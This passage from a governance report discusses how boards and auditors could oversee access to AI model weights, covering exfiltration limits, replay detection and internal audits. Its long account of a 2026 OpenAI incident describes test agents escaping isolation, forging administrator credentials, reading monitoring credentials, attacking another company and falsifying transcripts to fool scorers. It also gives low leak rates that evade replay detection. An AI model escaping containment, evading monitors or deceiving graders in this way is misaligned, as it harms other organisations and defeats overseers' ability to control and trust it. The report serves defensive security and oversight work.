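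The DOJ's lawyers rely on logs that the FBI produces and have no access to the search system themselves. They have sometimes discovered functions whose use was not logged by watching FBI staff use the system. An AI developer's auditor could look for such gaps deliberately by asking an engineer to load a model in every way the engineer knows, then checking whether each access appears in the log.

Another objection is that a high compliance rate can still mean many violations. After the second audit, Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center pointed to "a baseline of 8,000 violations per year", as Austin County News Online reported, and argued that the government should need a warrant. At the invented developer, 98.6% compliance would mean 50,400 violations a quarter. Improvement also may not last. *Internal Procedures Will Not Fix FISA 702* (2023), from the digital rights group CDT, lists assurances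 from 2013 and 2016 that the FBI had expanded its training, but the later violations still occurred. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General declined to conclude from one good year that the problems were over.

The audits also had problems. The FBI's unit for national security audits had three employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen posts vacant. Some witnesses feared that staff were avoiding legitimate searches because of the paperwork, the repeated questions from two sets of reviewers and the threat of losing access, which some people called "FISA jail". Nobody has established how much of the fall in searches this explains. Researchers who submit automated jobs might be discouraged in the same way, and an auditor could spare them some questions by collecting the machine records first.

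### Replaying a model's replies

The last step of a deep audit is hard to apply to a serving job, because the job's output may be millions of replies to customers. If an intruder controlled the serving machine, those replies could leak the weights a little at a time while looking normal to a reader.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a developer to check for this by replaying replies. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but a computer can repeat the choice if it has the same prompt and the same seed, the starting point for its random numbers. A separate, trusted machine generates the reply again and compares it with the original. If the serving machine has tampered with the reply, some tokens should differ.

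Honest machines don't match exactly either, because GPUs can round the same sum in slightly different ways. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that between 41% and 87% of honest replies, depending on the model, differed from the replay in at least one token. An alarm after every difference would be useless. Their method instead grades differences by how hard they are to explain by rounding, and accumulates evidence over many replies:

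```
new score  =  old score × (1 + λ × (A − q))

A = 1 if the reply contains a suspicious difference, otherwise 0
q = a cautious estimate of how often honest replies contain one
λ = the weight given to this reply, chosen before it arrives
```

The score starts at 1, and the alarm goes off at 200. If q is 0.1 and λ is 2, a suspicious reply multiplies the score by 2.8 and any other reply multiplies it by 0.8. Six suspicious replies in a row would set off the alarm, but one or two among many ordinary replies would not. The full method averages seven such scores, one for each grade of difference.

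If the machine is honest and q is not too low, the score does not tend to rise, and by a standard theorem the chance that it *ever* reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the chance that they set q too low. The chance of any false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues, whereas an ordinary detector keeps producing false alarms as the log grows. The limit applies to each monitored stream of replies, so a developer with 1,000 streams could expect up to ten false alarms.

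They tested the method on four open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. In the easier setting, where the attacker did not know the seed, the alarm went off in all 1,000 trial runs for every model, after a median of 6 to 14 replies. It never went off for honest replies. The runs reshuffled the same 250 replies, so they are weaker evidence than 1,000 separate experiments. The researchers compared this with an alarm that went off at the first token Rinberg and colleagues' rule classed as dangerous. That alarm missed this attack entirely and went off in every honest run, but Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to turn their classification into an alarm.

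An attacker who knew the seed was much harder to catch, especially at low leak rates.

| Model (attacker knows the seed) | Leak rate, bits per token | Runs with an alarm within 250 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

The second model's honest replies already differed so much from the replay that the leak did not stand out. A developer would have to measure this difference for its own models and machines, since results from one model or machine are weak evidence about another.

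At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a whole model would take a long time, since one terabyte of weights would need about 270 trillion tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that such rates would still be enough to steal small secrets.

The guarantee also depends on an initial period when the developer knows the machine is uncompromised. If an intruder is already in the machine during that period, the method treats the leak as normal. The attacker must be unable to alter the recorded replies, and the developer must recalibrate whenever the prompts, hardware or software change.

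Sampling works better for replay than for finding one bad job, because a leak through replies has to affect a great many of them. If the developer replayed a random 1 in 100 replies, the median alarm in the easier setting would come after roughly 600 to 1,400 replies instead of 6 to 14, and a busy service would produce that many very quickly. The serving machine must not be able to determine which replies the developer will check. Replay would not detect an intruder who copied the weight files directly over the network, because the replies to customers would stay the same.

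## Reducing the number of accesses that need review

An intruder who copies weight files inside a data centre still has to get them out. A developer could keep usable weights only in weight enclaves, which are isolated groups of machines with a few exits that limit how fast data can leave. Most of the invented developer's 5 million daily access events would then matter much less, and directors could review the exits instead of the reads. A reload after a fault would move weights from one protected machine to another, and a hijacked job that read every checkpoint could not send them out quickly.

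A physical limit on outgoing data slows a thief whom nobody has noticed, even one with a valid credential and an approved purpose. The other three methods depend on somebody recognising misuse, and an intruder can follow the written rules, hide among a detector's false alarms and be missed by a random sample.

The invented developer could give its board one page a quarter:

| Board's page (illustration) | Quarter's figure |
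|---|---|
| Enclaves that hold usable weights | 3 |
| Network exits from them | 7 |
| Full copies carried between enclaves | 12 |
| Changes to an exit or its limit | 4 |
| Emergency exceptions | 1 |

The last three rows contain 17 items. Directors could spend three minutes on each and finish within an hour.

### How a limit on outgoing data buys time

The calculation is short:

```
time to remove a model  =  size of the copy / rate at which data can leave
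```

Sending out one terabyte at one megabyte a second takes about 11.6 days, or about 2.9 days if the data is compressed fourfold. Thieves could plausibly compress a model that much, because weights commonly take up 16 bits each and, as RAND pointed out, models still perform decently at 4. Part of a model might also be dangerous by itself. RAND therefore advised developers to assume that the weights are at least ten times smaller than their files. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, likewise found that ordinary compression is a poor guide to how small a stolen copy could be, so a limit on outgoing data needs a wide margin.

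RAND gave example limits for the top three of its five security levels. Security Level 3 (SL3) should stop criminal groups and insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers, and SL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The table applies the limits to a one-terabyte model.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full copy | Compressed fourfold | Ten times smaller |
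|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 2.9 days | 1.2 days |
| SL3 example: 1% of the model's size a year | 100 years | 25 years | 10 years |
| SL4 example: 5% a year | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| SL5 example: 50 gigabytes a month | 20 months | 5 months | 2 months |

The SL5 limit applies to a network with no outside connections, so it is not as loose as it looks beside the other two. Several people must approve anything that leaves the network, and each storage device may hold no more than a hundredth of the weights. The SL3 limit covers only some kinds of access, whereas the SL4 limit covers all connections combined.

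Directors should ask for the total across all exits, because the amounts allowed under individual limits can add up to a large leak. RAND suggested that a developer could give up to 50 researchers a monthly quota of one gigabyte each. Together they could remove 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model, although RAND's example limit for the same kind of access was 1%.

### From central copies to weight enclaves

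In its 2024 report, RAND recommended that developers keep weights in a few centrally managed places and stop researchers from making extra copies. People would use the weights only through restricted interfaces, such as one that accepts text and returns text. The restriction has to cover repeated use as well as single requests, because someone could extract all the weights by repeatedly running a program that returns one at a time.

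The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, has turned these ideas into a draft standard with help from security staff at AI developers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) places weight enclaves inside a larger network with no connection to the outside world. Training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internal workings take place inside an enclave if they need direct access to the weights. Other research happens in the larger network.

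Only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed may run in an enclave. The draft bans interactive coding in enclaves, so a researcher can't open a command line there and experiment with the weights. Each enclave is at a single site, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it.

Signatures alone do not make the code safe. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could combine several authorised operations into a sequence that leaks data. They suggest that the chips could accept only approved sequences, but current commercial chips cannot prevent such attacks. Some of these chips also depend on the main processor for protections that the AI chip would control itself under the draft's proposal.

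The March 2026 draft is version 0.1 and covers only part of what SL5 would require. It concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It adds guidance to a NIST catalogue of security controls but has no section on the catalogue's audit-log controls. It mentions tamper-evident logging only once, in a line about checking the chips. Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 will also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards, so the gap reflects the draft's limited scope. Still, a developer that followed only this draft could build a strong enclave without keeping an adequate record of what happened inside it.

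### Two-person approval

Two-person approval prevents anyone from carrying out a sensitive action alone. It suits rare events, such as copying a whole model to a new site, but would be unworkable for 5 million reads a day. RAND recommended that several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, approve each full copy, and that no more than 20 people be able to make such copies. In the SL5 draft, one of the two people who approve an operation on weights must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

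The method fails if the two people conspire or the second approves without looking. Suppose two of the 20 authorised people are conspirators. If one of them can choose who approves a request, the other will approve it. If software picks the approver at random from the remaining 19, the chance of picking the accomplice is about 5%, and an honest colleague who refuses the request could become suspicious. The NIST catalogue similarly suggests that organisations consider rotating the duty.

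At SL4, RAND would have developers wait at least 24 hours between proposing and approving any change to the code that controls access to weights, which gives other people a chance to object. An attacker who took over two employees' computers overnight could not then get a change approved before morning.

### What Anthropic has built

Anthropic put some of these ideas into practice in the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic did not describe an equivalent procedure for automated jobs.

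Anthropic also introduced what it called preliminary limits on how much data could leave the systems that hold its weights. It expected to lower them until a thief would find it very difficult to remove a model before someone noticed, and thought it might eventually have to disconnect the weights from outside networks. Imposing the limits had already forced the company to learn how data flowed out of its systems. Anthropic gave no figures, but it found that the limits and two-person approval made access to weights easier to monitor, which gives some support to reducing accesses before trying to review them.

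The original safeguards had a large gap. In May 2025, Anthropic amended its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect against any "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as people who had, or could request, access to systems that process weights. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Two-person approval would still have hindered sophisticated insiders, but Anthropic did not promise that its defences would stop them.

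*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic's ASL-3 measures remain and that its security must now also protect against insiders. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including chief executives, and refers to RAND's SL4.

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its protections were not yet good enough for its next generation of models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and the security of the weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). He said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic could extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model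 to address security* (2026). The company is not known to have published its current limit on outgoing data, so outsiders can't calculate how long it would take to steal the weights.

### Several sites and cloud partners

A limit on how fast weights can leave a site slows legitimate transfers as well as theft. At 5% of the weights a year, sending a one-terabyte model to a second site would take 20 years. The SL5 draft therefore forbids direct network connections between enclaves and requires encrypted physical media for any transfer above the limit.

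This could rule out training one model across several sites. Poolside's reinforcement learning, for example, sends new weights to other machines every two training steps, which is too often for a courier. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could exchange updates once a day on physical media. They leave open whether encrypted long-distance links could be secure enough to replace the couriers. One delivery a day would add 90 crossings a quarter to the hypothetical developer's 17 items. Reviewing them all at three minutes each would take the board more than five hours, so it would again have to rely on a summary or a sample.

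Cloud partners add exits for the weights that the developer doesn't fully control. Anthropic offers Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft services (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, 2026). According to its ASL-3 report, Anthropic requires partners to apply equivalent controls, including logical separation, audit logs and approval of access for model deployments. RAND doubted that a standard cloud service could meet SL4, although a more specialised one might. Any cloud arrangement at that level would need at least a separate room for the developer's hardware.

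For directors, a list of exits should cover every partner that holds usable weights as well as the developer's own buildings. An auditor would also need access to the partners' logs.

### The cost to research

The experts RAND interviewed had a "heated debate" about limits on outgoing data. Some thought the limits extremely useful and compatible with legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and severely harmful to that work. They also disagreed about whether a developer must bring the number of people with access down to the low tens.

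RAND acknowledged that many existing research methods would break its rules, including popular software for debugging and for studying how models work, because they give researchers full access to the weights. The ban on interactive coding would be especially disruptive. ByteDance's engineers restarted one training job ten times for debugging in less than a day. If each fix had to wait a day for testing and a signature, the same work would take ten days.

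The SL5 draft reduces this burden by letting researchers test unreviewed code outside the enclaves, where they can also use lower-risk models. This helps if an idea behaves the same way on a smaller model, but some faults appear only at full scale. Exceptions made to investigate those faults would accumulate, and each would weaken the claim that directors need to review only a few limits. Anthropic's 2025 report listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its plans, which suggests that the company already had some. A board should see the number and age of open exceptions along with the limits.

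### Replies to customers

A serving system has to send data out continuously. Suppose one of the invented developer's enclaves sends customers 10 billion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, which is 40 gigabytes a day or 463 kilobytes a second. RAND's SL4 example would allow only about 1.6 kilobytes a second for a one-terabyte model. If the developer set the limit on outgoing data high enough to serve its customers, an intruder who took over the exit could send out a copy of that model a tenth the size of the original in two and a half days.

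The SL5 draft avoids the problem by having no public service on its network. Thiergart and colleagues designed it mainly for a developer whose models do AI research internally. They assume in their limit that a model is much larger than the outputs that must leave, and they call for other controls where it isn't. An enclave can reduce its output by removing the model's hidden reasoning from replies or by sending only summarised results. For public services, RAND proposed sealed devices that could run a model but never release its weights, though it knew of none that existed.

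Until such devices exist, a developer needs a way to check the replies themselves, such as replay on a trusted machine. It also needs to watch for customers who use replies to train a rival model, a practice called distillation. These customers copy a model's abilities without touching its weights, so limits on weight transfers would not stop them, and the weight log would show only ordinary serving jobs. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that new defences have cut the amount of data these customers collect by about 90% to 99%.

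### Misuse inside the enclave

Someone can misuse a model without removing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case that came to light through an outside tip to Anthropic in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain a credential for Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. They used the models outside their assigned work, and this means of access stayed open for several weeks. Nobody took any weights, so even a perfect limit on weight transfers would not have revealed the misuse.

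An approved job could also damage weights or insert a hidden flaw during fine-tuning, and neither requires a large outgoing transfer. The SL5 draft treats sabotage by a misaligned AI model as an insider threat, but this version has no measures specifically against it.

The boundary itself can be faulty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a misconfiguration in another company's test environment let them reach the internet. The incidents did not involve weight enclaves, but they show why a diagram of closed exits is weak evidence. RAND recommended that software inside the protected area continually try to contact an outside address. The developer could report the number of attempts and any successes to directors as evidence of whether the exits work as described.

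### Events that still need another method

Enclaves change what a reviewer has to look for, but automated reads of the weights continue inside them. The hypothetical developer would still need the job number and approved purpose for each read.

| Event | What the enclave limits | Review still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reload after a fault | Removal of weights in bulk | Written rules that check the job, code and purpose |
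| Research or fine-tuning | Unsigned code and removal of weights in bulk | Deep audits of whether the stated purpose was true |
| Replies to customers | Total volume of outgoing data | Anomaly detection and replay |
| Full copy to another site or partner | Copies without two approvers | A deep audit of every copy, including what happened to the drives |
| Change to an exit's limit | Changes without two approvers | Written rules and a test of the new limit |

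The developer could therefore shift reviewers towards the places where weights or replies can leave. An auditor with time for 2,995 deep audits a quarter could use 299 of them on jobs whose data never left an enclave, which is still enough to test for a violation rate of 1%. The other 2,696 could go to serving jobs, copies between sites, partners' systems and exceptions.

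## How machine identities and alerts failed at OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to pass ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and were looking for solutions and clues about how the test was scored. The incident was not a theft of OpenAI's weights, but it is relevant to weight access because it involved automated jobs, a shared credential and several alerts that staff had to interpret.

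The main source is OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, published their own account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or remedies, so the account of what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, relies mostly on OpenAI's own statements.

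### What staff knew and when

| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | OpenAI has not said |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
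| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the service that supplies software packages to agents | They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual identity-related calls | Responders began stopping ExploitGym, and connected the two incidents on 20 July |

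On 5 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand what communication between agents meant. Their own responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

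Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning, so outsiders can't tell why on-call staff let the June run continue. One plausible explanation is that ExploitGym asks models to attack software, so staff who traced an apparent attack to it may have thought they had explained the attack.

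Two employees had raised the broader problem months earlier. They emailed senior executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times story reprinted by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that testing had to move quickly to meet release dates, and the employees said no extra security followed. OpenAI responded that it takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for them, according to a Chinese summary of the story, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026).

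Even after the alert that led to the discovery, responders took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the evaluation. The alert arrived at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. At 14:43, agents started reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool itself. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule would have required them to act by about 12:33.

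OpenAI has not reported any tampering with the monitoring tool. But an intruder with a monitoring tool's credentials may be able to alter the evidence investigators rely on, so a developer should keep the log's latest fingerprint somewhere those credentials don't give access to.

### One credential for many jobs

In May, OpenAI's agents used the package service's shared credential to leave one another notes, without needing to exploit a software flaw. In late June, they used the same credential as a starting point for gaining administrator rights.

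If each job had used its own credential, responders on 27 June could probably have used the service's log to count the jobs involved, and that count might have changed their decision.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs on 5 and 6 July. By 8 July the agents were communicating again, through functions of the service that required no credential. On 13 July they obtained the key the service used to sign credentials, and used it to make themselves an administrator credential that the service accepted. Six days later, agents in a separate run found a leftover copy of the key and did the same.

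The method described earlier for linking jobs to purposes depends on a similar key. At the invented developer, someone who stole the key could issue a credential that cited P-017 for any job, and the log would show an approved purpose for every read. The developer should therefore keep the key in separate hardware, replace it after any suspected compromise, and check the credentials that the weight store accepts against the scheduler's list of jobs.

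Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Software could easily find such accounts by comparing existing accounts with an approved list every day. OpenAI has not published when the models created most of the 22, so outsiders can't calculate how much earlier a daily comparison would have exposed them.

### The checkpoint that turned up late

By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using the model family behind most of the attack was shut down, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first public disclosure to say that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype involved and restricted researchers' access to it. The next day, staff found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

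The public statement may have been accurate, since it concerned one prototype and the checkpoint could have come from a related model. The internal report of 23 July was incomplete. OpenAI had assigned teams from across the company and hired outside specialists, but still needed another six days to find a checkpoint that was in use. A developer that has never searched this thoroughly has little basis for telling its board that it knows where every copy is.

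An unused copy would be even harder to find. No job reads it, so even a perfect record of this quarter's reads would not reveal it. The developer would need to record every write and copy from the start, search its storage for large files, and check those files against the records. A search by cryptographic fingerprint finds only identical files, so it would miss a copy that a job had compressed or rearranged for a different number of GPUs. To find those copies, the developer would need a record of which files each job read and which files it produced from them.

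OpenAI later moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. New keys help protect encrypted copies that nobody has found, provided the old keys stop working everywhere, but they don't protect unencrypted copies. A careful report to directors would give the number of copies found, the storage searched and the search date.

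### What the four answers would have shown

OpenAI has published the dates and failures above. What different controls would have changed is inferred, and the package service was not a system for storing model weights.

Written rules would probably have helped most in May. The service existed to supply packages, so a rule that let evaluation jobs only fetch packages should have blocked the first notes. The same rule would have failed in July, when, as Wijk and colleagues explain, agents sent messages using only the permissions they needed to install packages. Once agents had administrator credentials, a policy engine that accepted those credentials would have recorded their requests as permitted.

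The refusals might have been more informative. On 6 July, soon after the rebuild, the service rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. About 35 hours later, an attempt succeeded. A daily list of refused requests, grouped by job, would have shown a security reviewer those three a day before the successful attempt, though perhaps among many harmless ones. The board would have seen them only in its next quarterly total, if at all.

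OpenAI's anomaly detection worked insofar as it raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. The first two alerts reached people who could have stopped the evaluations permanently but did not. A quarterly summary for directors might have accurately described the June case as "scanning traced to a cyber evaluation; no need to stop the run", which would have given a director no reason to ask questions.

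A summary organised by the service affected, rather than by alert, would have looked worse because it would have shown three increasingly serious cases involving the same package service in 40 days, seen by different groups of staff. The May team would have needed to file its observation where the later responders could find it. A head of security could then have seen the pattern by 5 July, before the attack on Hugging Face.

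OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring, which examines models' reasoning and actions, would have caught the early activity and paged security staff more than a day before the breach. Its monitors at the time did not run on these evaluations. The estimate comes from the company that missed the warnings, and OpenAI has not published the test behind it. OpenAI also used what it knew about the incident to improve the monitors it used to review old runs, and it has not said whether this affected the estimate. If "more than a day" means a day or two, the new monitoring would have paged security staff nearly two weeks after staff received the June alert. The 30-minute rule may therefore matter more than the earlier warning from new monitoring.

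Auditing a random sample of the ExploitGym agents would have had good odds of finding the misconduct, but probably too late. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents from 8 July. Even if there were 90,000, the 1,200 on the message board would be 1.3% of them, and a random sample of 299 would have a 98% chance of including at least one. If the 1,200 were instead among the invented developer's 3.6 million jobs in a quarter, the same sample would have less than a 10% chance, and a sample of 2,995 would have about a 63% chance. An auditor who waited for the quarter to end would have drawn the sample 11 weeks after the attack.

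The auditor would also have had to question whether the transcripts, the records of each agent's reasoning and actions, were accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale, because the agents believed that an automated scorer would read them. OpenAI wrote that it had seen attempts to trick graders, but that none of the attempts targeting the record of an agent's tool use had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings may concern different runs or different records. Whether or not they do, an auditor should compare a transcript with a log that the agent could not write to, such as the network's. The volume of transcripts was also a problem. The investigators had about 1,300 very long ones and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, though they said these agents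 were often unreliable.

The incident most weakens the case for fewer accesses and closed exits. OpenAI ran ExploitGym in an environment with no direct internet access, so a page for directors that listed direct exits would have shown none. The agents got out through the package service, which had internet access. OpenAI acknowledged that blocking direct access is not enough when jobs can reach shared services that lead outside. A list of exits therefore has to include every service that a protected machine can contact, and every place that service can contact. A limit on the total volume leaving the network might still have slowed a theft of weights by this route, but the agents did not try to steal weights, so the incident did not test such limits.

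### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the package service from this research environment. High-risk jobs must now run in isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, and OpenAI is restricting research clusters to a short list of outside destinations. It is also adding decoys that set off an alarm when an intruder touches them, and automated tests of its controls. OpenAI said it was further controlling access to weights but gave no details.

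The changes to escalation respond more directly to what went wrong in June. OpenAI is writing rules for which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. It is also building tools to halt all evaluations of one type at once, and to end a run automatically if the people paged do not answer. In August it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its response to dangerous capabilities.

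Most of these were plans or work in progress when OpenAI announced them. The published plan doesn't commit to giving every job its own identity or recording its purpose, although the shared credential was part of the original problem. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting them (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). That process could provide a channel for reporting observations like the one in May.

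### What the board committee heard

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, oversaw the review of the incident. OpenAI said in July that it was regularly briefing the committee on its new infrastructure controls and their effects. OpenAI has not published what the committee knew before the public disclosure about the warnings of May, June and early July, or whether anyone told the committee about the checkpoint found on 29 July.

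The committee later heard from people outside management, three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed in October. Two of them had worked on the investigation. OpenAI said that the three had broken its rules on handling information, and did not link the dismissals to the incident or to METR, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI had told him that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was his job. He and the other two, Wang and Balesni, wrote to the committee and two advisory groups in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, warning that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Outsiders can't settle the dispute over the dismissals. The fear would matter whatever the reason for the dismissals, because employees were the first to notice the message board, six weeks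 before the agents reached Hugging Face.

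## Whether directors should see the records or rely on auditors

When employees are afraid to speak, directors depend more on what managers choose to tell them. A board that wants another source of information about access to weights can have independent auditors examine the records or look at some of them itself.

Supporters of auditors argue that directors are there to oversee managers, and lack the time and training to investigate jobs. Trained auditors can trace hundreds of jobs a quarter. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2024 that AI developers need internal auditors, who work for a company but report to its board instead of the managers they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could organise this. The auditors would give the board assurance, which is a statement,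 backed by evidence, that a control works.

People on the other side have seen, or fear, managers reporting on themselves. Helen Toner, a director of OpenAI until 2023, said in a 2024 podcast interview that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. By her account, directors therefore could not know how well those processes worked. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, responded that an outside review had found that concerns about product safety or security did not lead the board to dismiss Altman in 2023. That finding did not settle whether the information had been accurate.

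Williams and Freund complained in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* in March 2026 that Anthropic is in effect "grading its own homework", because it sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They were writing about what the public sees, but a board that received only management's reports would have the same problem.

Neither Toner nor Williams and Freund proposed that directors read access logs, and Gomez and colleagues do not want boards to rely on management's summaries. They disagree about how much an auditor's report differs from such a summary. If managers choose the auditor, limit what it can see and can dismiss it, its report may leave out the same failures as management's summary.

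### What the law requires of directors

Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies, so their directors have a duty of oversight, usually called the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. Directors can be liable if they make no attempt to create a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they have one and consciously ignore it. Shareholders who sue must show bad faith, which means more than carelessness, and most of these lawsuits fail.

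*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is a well-known exception. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries carried listeria, and three people died. According to the shareholder's complaint, managers had received warnings about contamination, but the board had no food-safety committee and no regular procedure for hearing about the subject. Its minutes recorded some favourable news from managers but not the warnings. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was essential to a company that made only ice cream.

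The directors of SolarWinds, a software company, fared better when investors sued after hackers hid malicious code in a product that went to as many as 18,000 customers. The directors had assigned cybersecurity to committees, but the full board allegedly heard nothing about it for more than two years. Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in 2023. The Chancery judge thought the reporting was poor but saw no bad faith, and noted that the investors had not accused the directors of letting the company break the law.

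These cases set a low minimum, which a board would probably meet if it regularly received even a short report on access to weights and responded to any warnings in it. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, or from experts chosen with reasonable care. This supports relying on auditors, but a board can meet its legal duty and still know very little about who uses the weights.

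California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, does not require directors to inspect access records or commission an audit. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights and what internal governance they use to carry it out. Developers must also give safety staff a way to report dangers anonymously. At least once a quarter, they must share those reports and their responses with officers and directors, except anyone accused of wrongdoing in a report.

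SB 53 could make a Delaware lawsuit easier to bring. A developer that ignored its own published measures for securing weights could be breaking California law, so its directors might be unable to rely on one of the points that helped SolarWinds's directors. No court is known to have ruled on this argument.

Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Gomez and colleagues, Commitment 8 of the code requires a signatory to make somebody responsible for assessing whether its handling of systemic risks is adequate and for reporting the results to the board or an equivalent body. The signatory can decide who does this and how, and does not have to show directors the underlying records.

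### How internal auditors could examine weight access

Gomez and colleagues divide internal audits into three levels. A model-level audit examines how the model behaves, for example whether it reliably refuses dangerous requests. A system-level audit covers the technology and procedures around the model, including access controls, logging and the protection of weights. A governance-level audit checks whether the right people make decisions with the right information.

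A review of weight access is mainly a system-level audit, but it must also cover governance, as OpenAI's failure in June 2026 shows. The security tool worked, but the staff who received its alert let the run continue, so an auditor who tested only the tool would have passed it. Auditing governance alone can also miss problems. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had written policies for handling incidents but left known security flaws unpatched before its 2017 breach.

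The auditors could be employees, outside contractors or a mixture. Employees know the systems and can work inside the company's existing security, but outsiders may distrust their findings. An engineer who moved into the audit team might also have to check controls they had designed. Contractors look more independent, although some also sell consulting to the companies they audit, and the developer has to show them sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues favour an employed head of audit who brings in outside specialists. This gives the developer more control over who sees what.

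With shared staffing, outside specialists could still end up judging a summary of weight access instead of the logs themselves. Gomez and colleagues suggest that these specialists could rely on checked answers from the internal team when the evidence is too sensitive to share. They cite a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, carried out by METR, the research organisation that later investigated OpenAI's incident. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions instead of inspecting the most sensitive evidence itself. Letting the outside specialists choose which jobs to review and trace at least a few to the original log entries would avoid this problem.

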